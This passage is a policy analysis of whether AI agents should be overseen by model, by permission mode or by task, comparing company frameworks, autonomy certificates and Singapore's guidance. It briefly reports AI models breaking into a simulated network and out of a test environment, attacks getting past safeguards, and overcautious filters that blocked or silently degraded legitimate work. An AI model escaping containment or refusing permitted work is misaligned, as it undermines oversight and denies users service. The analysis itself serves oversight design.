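OpenAI's framework comes closest because it can require a new assessment even if the model stays exactly the same. It applies when a significant change in the "deployment conditions" of an existing model means that earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Examples include letting customers train the model further, releasing its weights (the trained parameters needed to run it) and adding significant new features.

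### Would a new unattended mode count?

The table compares two hypothetical cases for each company. In the first, the company has built the office assistant and adds an unattended mode without training the model any further. In the second, it lets the same model run AI research unattended for its own staff.

| | Unattended mode for customers | Unattended AI research inside the company |
|---|---|---|
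| **OpenAI** | Possibly, if the mode is a significant new feature and the earlier reports no longer fit. | Yes, if the agent substantially extends what AI can do. |
| **Anthropic** | Not by itself. If a Risk Report relied on the old arrangement, Anthropic should report the change, usually in the next report. | Yes, if the research is large-scale and fully autonomous. |
| **Google DeepMind** | Not by itself, because the model has had no new training. | The company must review the risk first if the model has reached a relevant threshold. |

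Anthropic's rule on internal research is the closest to a mode rule in the three policies. Its Risk Reports must include any internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", a phrase that combines a task with a degree of autonomy. On its own, this requirement would be easy to avoid, because a research team could keep one person clicking "approve" and argue that the work was not fully autonomous. But Anthropic presents it as a minimum, and must include other internal models if it judges that they raise the risk enough.

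Google DeepMind's framework defines "high-risk internal deployments" by what staff use the model for. Its examples are building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. Either use would still be high-risk if a researcher approved every step. But the framework lets reviewers consider how much access the model has and who monitors it, so supervision can affect whether the company accepts the risk.

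These rules are stricter about a developer's own use than about its customers' use because developers consider their own use more dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside Anthropic than through customers' use. That may well be right for catastrophes, but the argument doesn't extend to smaller accidents, since far more people use the products than work at the company, and many of them give an agent access to their own files.

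In all three policies, the company itself decides whether a change is "significant" or "material", and a vendor that wants to launch an unattended mode has a commercial reason to find that the mode changes little. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes OpenAI's attention to misaligned models inside the company but complains that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

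### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI has treated a new agentic product as a reason for a new assessment. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and use information from a customer's connected accounts. OpenAI published a separate safety report for it, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*. It also treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which required stronger safeguards. The company called this classification a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

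The case shows that a developer can assess a model and its tools as one system. It is weaker evidence that a developer would assess a new mode the same way, because OpenAI had also trained the agent's model to use those tools. The model and the product were both new, so we can't tell whether new permissions alone would have prompted the assessment.

ChatGPT agent also had two kinds of protection. It asked users to confirm consequential steps such as purchases, which helps when the agent has misunderstood its user or a website has tricked it. But confirmation doesn't stop a user who wants to make a weapon, because that user will approve. The biological safeguards, which included automated monitoring of conversations, therefore had to work without the user's cooperation.

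Permission modes have the same limitation. They let users decide how far to trust an agent, but do little to protect other people from those users. A person seeking help with a biological weapon could ask for instructions in an ordinary chat, where the AI takes no actions. Developers therefore have good reason to ignore modes when they assess this kind of misuse.

### One model, two products

Anthropic sells one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both have "the same underlying model", but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply through a verification programme.

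A capability test of the model would classify both products the same way. Anthropic nevertheless treats them as different risks, based on who the customer is and which requests the product will answer. Neither product's name indicates how closely anyone supervises the agent. A hospital laboratory with access to Mythos could require human approval for every action the agent takes, or for none.

The safeguards in Fable also work request by request, which makes them a kind of task rule. When Anthropic launched the first version in June, Fable 5 passed some requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that these included certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation* (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic said the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions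 on average and admitted they sometimes caught harmless requests.

Fable 5 shows that a developer can restrict tasks inside a general-purpose product without asking users to declare what they are doing. But Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards cautious, so some customers lost access to the stronger model for legitimate work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) found this effect in Anthropic's own figures for the next version. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

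Users can also object if a product changes models without telling them. At first, Fable 5 gave worse answers to some requests for help with AI research without telling users. After a backlash, Anthropic began openly passing requests for help with training frontier models to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A researcher who tested Fable 5 before the change could have recorded a poor result without knowing that a safeguard had caused it.

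### A waiting period for one use

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a rule based on how a model is used. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei described the rule as an experiment and a first small step towards preventing AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Anthropic can still use the model for other work during that period, such as testing its safety.

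The rule applies in every mode. An engineer who used the new model to design a better training method would break it even if they approved every command, while an unattended agent that searched for security flaws would not. This suits the concern behind the rule, since a model's ideas could make the next model much more capable even if a person approved each file edit.

Anthropic still has to decide which research counts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation that include limits on this kind of self-improvement. Amodei acknowledges that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data. Better filtering can make the next model more capable, so that job might or might not count. Safety research is similarly hard to classify, because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably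 may also make it more useful. The EU AI Act's "intended purpose" raises much the same difficulty, except that in Anthropic's case the company that writes the description also does the work.

Critics doubt that two weeks is long enough to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if dangerous AI were six generations of models away, the rule would delay it by 84 days. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Häggström argues that Anthropic should adopt the longer period without waiting for its competitors.

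The disagreement is mainly about how long the wait should be and who should go first. Restricting a use could be sensible even if 14 days is too short. But outsiders would need to see records of what Anthropic's staff asked the model to do, since they couldn't detect a breach from the model's name or mode.

### Which configuration should evaluators test?

Developers usually test for dangerous capabilities with the strongest configuration they can build. OpenAI's framework calls for the most capable system settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. Google DeepMind gives the model extra computing power while it runs, along with *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It tests both what the model can do on its own and what people are likely to build with it after release.

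Testing a model in its strongest setup is a reasonable way to classify it. An attacker will look for the best setup, and testers who used a weaker one might wrongly conclude that the model was harmless. If a model can't plan a serious cyberattack with every advantage, it probably can't do so in an ordinary mode with fewer tools. A single demanding test can therefore rule out a danger for many products.

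A model's test score can depend heavily on the setup used. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A rule for models that score above 90% would cover Astra with the first setup but not the second, so a rule based on scores has to specify the setup. The test measures reasoning, so the difference is not evidence about permission modes.

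A test of the strongest configuration gives an upper limit on what the model can do, but not on how much harm a product may cause by accident, because a weaker configuration can be less safe. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own tests of attacks on its 5.1 models, every successful attack worked on the weaker model to which the safeguards had passed the request. A tester who examined only the stronger of Fable's two models would have missed all of these attacks.

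Tests of maximum capability also leave out the people and checks meant to stop mistakes. They can't show whether a recruiter notices that the assistant is about to email the wrong applicants, or how often an automated check blocks a dangerous command. Those questions require testing the people and checks directly, as in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers.

### A test with the safeguards off

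On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a test that shows both the strength and the limits of this approach. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. According to the institute's report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the network was well protected and had no deliberately planted weakness. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken into it.

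The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no defenders responded to the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. The result is still strong evidence that these models can carry out a difficult cyberattack under favourable conditions. The institute says it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The result is also a good reason to protect the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the models without OpenAI's safeguards.

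The test is much weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells. A customer who asked for the same attack would first have to get past the safeguards, and the test did not measure how hard that is. To measure it, the institute would have to let skilled attackers try to get past the safeguards in the product as sold. The test also doesn't help an ordinary company choose between Codex's Auto-review and Full Access modes. Such a company isn't planning an attack and needs to know how often the agent damages the company's systems in each mode.

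Safeguards can fail, so it is sensible to assume they will when deciding how carefully to guard a model. But if regulators treated every product as though its safeguards were off, a vendor would gain nothing under the rules by improving them. Anthropic would owe the same duties for Fable and Mythos, although it built one for the public and restricts access to the other.

### Is the model the right unit?

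The best argument for attaching oversight to the model is that its capabilities carry over into every mode and product. A user can quickly change the mode, and an attacker may find a way round a safeguard, but neither can easily give a model an ability it lacks. Assessing the model is also efficient, because many products share the same one. For weapons and deliberate cyberattacks, human approval offers little protection because the user wants the harm, and the model is a good place to start.

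The argument is much weaker for accidents. Even a highly capable agent cannot delete a live database it cannot reach, while a far less capable one could delete it by mistake if it had the password and nobody was watching. ExxonMobil's separate grades for capability and permission reflect this difference. Developers accept the point where they think the stakes are highest, since they consider access, reliance and use in their own rules on misalignment and internal research.

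However, what a model can access depends partly on its capability. Weaker models would probably have stayed inside the isolated test environment that OpenAI's models broke out of in July 2026. The more capable the model, the less a vendor can rely on a permission setting or isolated environment that it tested with an older model. A company that wants to run an agent unattended behind a network barrier therefore needs the model's cybersecurity test results to judge whether the barrier will hold.

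## What would oversight by mode or by task require?

Oversight by mode requires someone to establish how freely an agent can act in each mode, and to notice when that changes. Oversight by task requires a way to recognise risky work while the agent is doing it. Researchers and companies have designed systems for both, and Singapore's official guidance draws on both. These are proposals, company practices and advice rather than law.

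### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that sets the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue it to the developer. Their candidates for this role include government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as the evaluation group METR, and private companies.

The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a better agent or case. The certificate would be part of the agent's metadata, so other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

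Testers would measure the level with Feng and colleagues' pass-mark test, in which the agent gets more help each round. The helper could be a person or another AI system, and would log each intervention. Reaching level 1 takes five rounds, so testers could save time by starting at the level they expect.

This test can give a weak agent too low a level even if its developer built it to run alone. Because a certificate sets a ceiling, rating an agent too low is more dangerous than rating it too high. A certifying body should also try to make the agent act without the approval its level calls for. Such a test could have shown that Claude Code's Plan mode doesn't enforce its block on edits if the user started the session with Bypass available.

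The five levels also have no obvious place for an automated check, because they are based only on the user's involvement. The office assistant's user is not involved in either check mode or unattended mode, so both could be classed as level 5. Yet the automated check in Codex cut successful attacks on one model by more than two-thirds. A certificate would therefore have to describe the check separately.

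### What happens when the settings change

A certificate would cover an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though the process could be quicker for minor updates. For example, Feng and colleagues say that adding a tool that can alter a database creates new situations where the agent should ask for approval.

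This works well for an agent with one fixed setup. For a product with several modes, a single certificate would have to show the level of the most autonomous one. Claude Code would be at or near level 5 because of Bypass mode, so its certificate would be of little use to a company that uses only Manual mode. Each mode would need its own certificate.

An administrator who removes Bypass from the menu lowers the ceiling, but the vendor's certificate wouldn't show this. Connecting the agent to the payroll database changes its tools and may invalidate the certificate, and the vendor may never find out. The company would therefore also need proof of its own settings.

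Vendor updates may create the opposite problem of too many renewals. Anthropic changed the rules and the checking model in Auto mode within months. If each renewal took several weeks, a vendor with an urgent security fix would have to choose between delaying the fix and running an uncertified agent.

To keep certificates accurate, the software could compare its current setup with the certified one and switch to a more closely supervised mode if they differed. Without this or a similar check, a certificate describes the agent only as it was when tested.

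### Allowed autonomy levels

A company can also grant permission itself, one deployment at a time. Zheng and colleagues describe the five levels of permission on which ExxonMobil bases its decisions, each with an informal name for the human role.

| Level | Human role | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out a small task when a person calls it. |
| A2 | Instructions on | Give advice that people then act on. |
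| A3 | Eyes on | Do multi-step work, provided that a person approves its actions, it can reverse them, or other safeguards limit the harm. |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving individual steps. |
| A5 | Mind off | Run operations under policies that people set in advance. |

Reviewers first grade the agent's capability, which sets an upper limit on its permission. They then look for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

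This approach handles changed settings better than a certificate, because the organisation that changes them is the one that gave permission. But the company is judging its own risks, and an outside certificate would mean more to a customer or regulator than an internal grade.

Allowed autonomy isn't purely a mode scheme, since A3 depends on what the agent's actions do. Zheng and colleagues point out that a coding agent's changes to a shared code repository are reversible, but an agent's commands to a chemical plant are not. The same supervision could be enough for the coding agent and far too little for the agent at the plant.

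### Reversibility, reach and affected people

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates autonomy from *agency*, which is what an agent can see and affect, and gives agency its own five levels. At the lowest level, the agent can only reason about material it receives. The next four levels add, in order, safe internal tools, read-only access to outside sources, the ability to make changes that are easy to undo, and the ability to make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

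In this scheme, an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who approves it. A payment is just as hard to recover whether a manager approved it or the agent made it alone. But the two scales affect each other in practice. When an agent works with less supervision, people have fewer chances to correct it, so Safin and Balta would limit what it can access.

Two of their methods would suit the office assistant. *Tool fencing* puts limits inside a tool, so that it rejects a forbidden request whatever the AI model does. An email tool might accept only addresses the recruiter has approved. *Write staging* turns a final action into a draft. The assistant could prepare 200 rejections overnight and leave them unsent until the recruiter released them.

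It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that emails incoming documents to the right department. They count these emails as reversible because the recipient of a misdirected document can correct the mistake. Singapore's official guidance, however, lists sending communications among irreversible actions. Each position makes sense in some cases. A colleague can forward a stray invoice, but an applicant who receives a rejection by mistake may accept another job. A rule on "sending email" therefore also has to account for who receives it.

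Nannini and colleagues propose that providers start with an inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They argue that an agent's legal duties depend on its field of work, what it does to the outside world and whose rights are at stake. Two agents with the same design can have very different duties if one summarises meetings and the other screens CVs. For the office assistant, an inventory would separate ranking from reformatting because only ranking affects an applicant's chances. A list of file operations can't make that distinction.

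They also suggest using the inventory while the agent runs. It would have four layers: a field such as recruitment, a process within it, a type of decision, and the particular action. When the agent proposed an action, the software would find where it fits in these layers and look up the risks recorded there. It would then combine those risks with live information, such as the model's confidence, to decide what oversight the action needed. The same type of decision could therefore get more oversight on one occasion than on another.

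### Three tiers in Claude Code

Claude Code's Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers: reading and searching, edits inside the project folder, and everything else. When the mode was new, Anthropic explained that edits inside the folder could skip the model that checks actions because programmers can review them in the project's version history.

The product can decide the first two tiers from simple facts about reversibility and reach, so it needs an AI model's judgement only for the third. For that tier, the checking model applied more than twenty default rules, which blocked actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or bypass review and affect other people's work. It then checked a list of exceptions and whether the user had authorised the action. Asking "can we fix this?" did not count as authorising a fix.

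The tiers make sense for code but would work badly in a personnel department. If the project folder contained CVs, a ranking of the applicants would be treated as a new file in the folder, and Auto mode would let the agent write it without review. The file is easy to delete, but its effect is much harder to undo once the recruiter has used it to invite five people to interview.

### Singapore's framework

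In January 2026, Singapore launched guidance for organisations that use AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy.

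It also divides risk factors into those that make a mistake more likely (autonomy and complex tasks) and those that make it more harmful (irreversible actions, sensitive data and permission to change records). Modes and actions therefore both matter, because a company that looks only at the mode knows something about how often things may go wrong but little about how bad the result could be.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and suggests that users may add their own limits. It wants software to enforce these limits where possible, because an agent can forget or bypass an instruction. It also advises companies to check whether approval still works, for example by measuring how often staff reject an action and how quickly they respond.

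One of its case studies is Dayos, a Singapore-based company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

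This is close to a working task rule, but Dayos could grade IT requests in advance because they fall into familiar types. The case study also gives the money saved but no error rate. A second company in the framework, X0PA, sells recruitment agents and requires human approval at shortlisting and final selection. An ordinary ask mode has no checkpoints on these decisions about applicants.

### One score for everything

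A regulator might prefer to combine these factors into a single grade. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and how widely harm could spread. A single 3 puts an agent in the top tier, as does autonomy level 5, so that many low scores can't hide one serious risk. The method also calculates an average, but this never changes the tier, because an agent counts as low-risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension.

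The office assistant would probably be in the top tier for every task and in every mode, because "regulated" data scores 3 and privacy law protects the personal data in CVs. A scheme with twelve dimensions would then produce the same result as a simple product rule.

The scores also depend heavily on who assigns them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so two companies could easily grade the same agent differently. The scale gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, but the paper's own example of an agent that handles purchases and payments scores 1 on that dimension and ends up in the middle tier.

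### The nine combinations again

Suppose a regulator tries two simple schemes on the office assistant. Under the *mode scheme*, ask mode is unrestricted, check mode requires an independent test of the automated check, and unattended mode requires special approval. Under the *action scheme*, the assistant can go ahead if its work is reversible, stays inside the company and doesn't affect anyone's prospects. Otherwise, a person has to approve the output that could cause harm, in this case the email or the ranked list. Reformatting the CVs is reversible because the assistant works on copies and keeps the originals.

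| Task | Mode | Mode scheme | Action scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reformat CVs** | Ask | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| | Check | Only with a tested check | Go ahead |
| | Unattended | Only with special approval | Go ahead |
| **Rank applicants** | Ask | Go ahead | Only if a person reviews the list before use |
| | Check | Only with a tested check | Only if a person reviews the list before use |
| | Unattended | Only with special approval | Only if a person reviews the list before use |
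| **Send rejections** | Ask | Go ahead | Go ahead, since a person approves each email |
| | Check | Only with a tested check | Wait for a person's approval |
| | Unattended | Only with special approval | Wait for a person's approval |

The two schemes lead to the same result only for reformatting and sending in ask mode. They differ most on unattended reformatting, which only the mode scheme restricts, and ranking in ask mode, which only the action scheme restricts. The action scheme is more sensible in both cases, because reformatting copies can do little damage and approving file operations doesn't test whether a ranking is sound.

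Sending in check mode is a harder case. A recruiter who has to approve 200 nearly identical emails may stop reading them, and a well-tested automated check might catch more mistakes than the recruiter would. Nobody seems to have tested people against automated checks on rejection emails, so the action scheme's preference for a person is partly a guess.

The action scheme restricts the four combinations that initially worried the regulator, as well as sending in check mode. Unlike the earlier task rule, it adds no burden for the department that already read every email, because that department already meets the scheme's condition.

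### Objections to rules on tasks and actions

Users choose tasks while the agent is running, so nobody can certify the tasks beforehand, but actions are much easier to certify. The vendor knows which tools the assistant has, and a tester can confirm that the email tool won't send anything without approval. Ranking people remains difficult because it needs no special tool. Software based on Nannini and colleagues' inventory would have to detect ranking from the request and the files, and it would sometimes be wrong. A cautious company could require review of every new document the assistant produces from applicants' files, but this would also cover harmless summaries and reformatted CVs.

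A series of harmless actions can also produce a harmful result. European regulators face a similar problem when vendors split one system into several, and the Commission's draft guidelines consider the combined purpose. On a smaller scale, auto mode treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the checking model evaluates what the program does. It also checks work that the agent passes to another agent. Zheng and colleagues likewise grade connected agents as one system, because several agents, each at capability level 3, can reach level 4 together.

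None of this fully solves the problem, because the checking model can miss harm that lies in the data. Anthropic designed it to see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the contents of files the agent has read. This makes it harder for hidden instructions to influence the checker. But it might see the assistant save "shortlist.csv" and not see how the assistant chose the names, so when the task is ranking, someone has to examine the finished list.

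Keeping records creates problems for privacy and for small companies. A full log of the assistant's work would contain another copy of every CV it read. Following IMDA's advice to measure how quickly staff respond and to look for reviewers whose decisions are unusual would also mean monitoring employees. A company could record only the type of action, the mode, the time and who approved the action. Another company in IMDA's framework, Terminal 3, gives its payroll agent reference numbers for employees and keeps their salaries and bank details in protected hardware. Vendors could build such record-keeping into their products so small companies wouldn't have to design their own.

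But although a brief log could prove that a recruiter opened the ranking before using it, it couldn't prove that the ranking was fair. Investigating a complaint of discrimination would require the ranking itself and probably the CVs. It seems a reasonable compromise to keep detailed records only for work that affects people's prospects and to audit a sample of the rest as Dayos does.

The most serious objection is that regulators could end up relying on the vendor's own checking model. Anthropic writes Auto mode's default rules, chooses the model that applies them and decides how many missed cases to accept in return for fewer interruptions. If the law required "an approved automated check", much of what that meant in practice would depend on those choices. Customers can also change the rules. If a company configured Auto mode to trust an outside service, a test of the default settings would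 no longer describe the setup the company was using.

Independent testing with private cases, as in the certificate proposal, would help, especially if approval lapsed when the vendor changed the checking model. Regulators could also avoid relying on such a model where a fixed limit would work. For example, comparing an email address with an approved list takes no judgement, and an outsider can verify the result. The objection is much stronger for ranking, because recognising a ranking request does take judgement. If a regulator let the vendor's model decide which requests count as ranking, the vendor would control the scope of the rule it is supposed to follow.

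### Approving a product for particular modes and tasks

The alternatives can be combined. A regulator, or a company buying the assistant, could approve the product for a set of modes and list the work permitted in each. This resembles the British scheme for self-driving cars, which authorises each feature for stated conditions. An approval for the office assistant might look like this:

| Mode | Permitted work |
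|---|---|
| Ask | All three tasks. A recruiter must review any ranking before using it. |
| Check | All three tasks, with the same review of rankings. The email tool accepts only people the recruiter has already rejected. |
| Unattended | Reformatting copies and ranking, with the same review. The email tool is off. |

In check mode, the recruiter decides once whom to reject, and the software compares every address with that decision. This is probably safer than asking the recruiter to click "approve" 200 times. Rankings get the same review in all three modes because the risk is the same. The mode changes only the conditions for sending, so most of the protection comes from the limits on tools and the review of the list.

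Some companies already combine the two approaches. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. By default, it can read files freely but must ask before editing them, running commands or using the network. Permission to edit lasts for one session, while permission for a command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious. Organisations can set stricter defaults for projects that involve live systems or sensitive data.

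The pharmaceutical company MSD uses five levels for its own agents. Simple agents go through a quick review, mid-level agents need an impact assessment, and the most independent may need a review by the company's technical architects. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and plans to have it in place before allowing higher levels of autonomy.

If the vendor changed only the unattended mode, a combined approval would let testers repeat the tests for that mode and leave the other approvals in place. A new underlying model would be more disruptive because it could affect every task in every mode.

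The main drawback is the number of combinations, since three modes and fifty tasks would give 150. For a general assistant, the approval would also need a rule for unlisted work, such as returning to ask mode. IMDA similarly recommends that software refuse new actions for which the company has no approval policy. The assistant would still have to recognise that a request wasn't on the list, and ask mode wouldn't protect applicants if the unlisted request was a reworded request to rank them.

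The combined design is therefore most practical for specialised products, such as a recruitment assistant with a short list of functions. For a general assistant, approving tools and data for each mode would be easier than approving tasks. A company that let the assistant read applicants' files would still need a recruiter to review the output.
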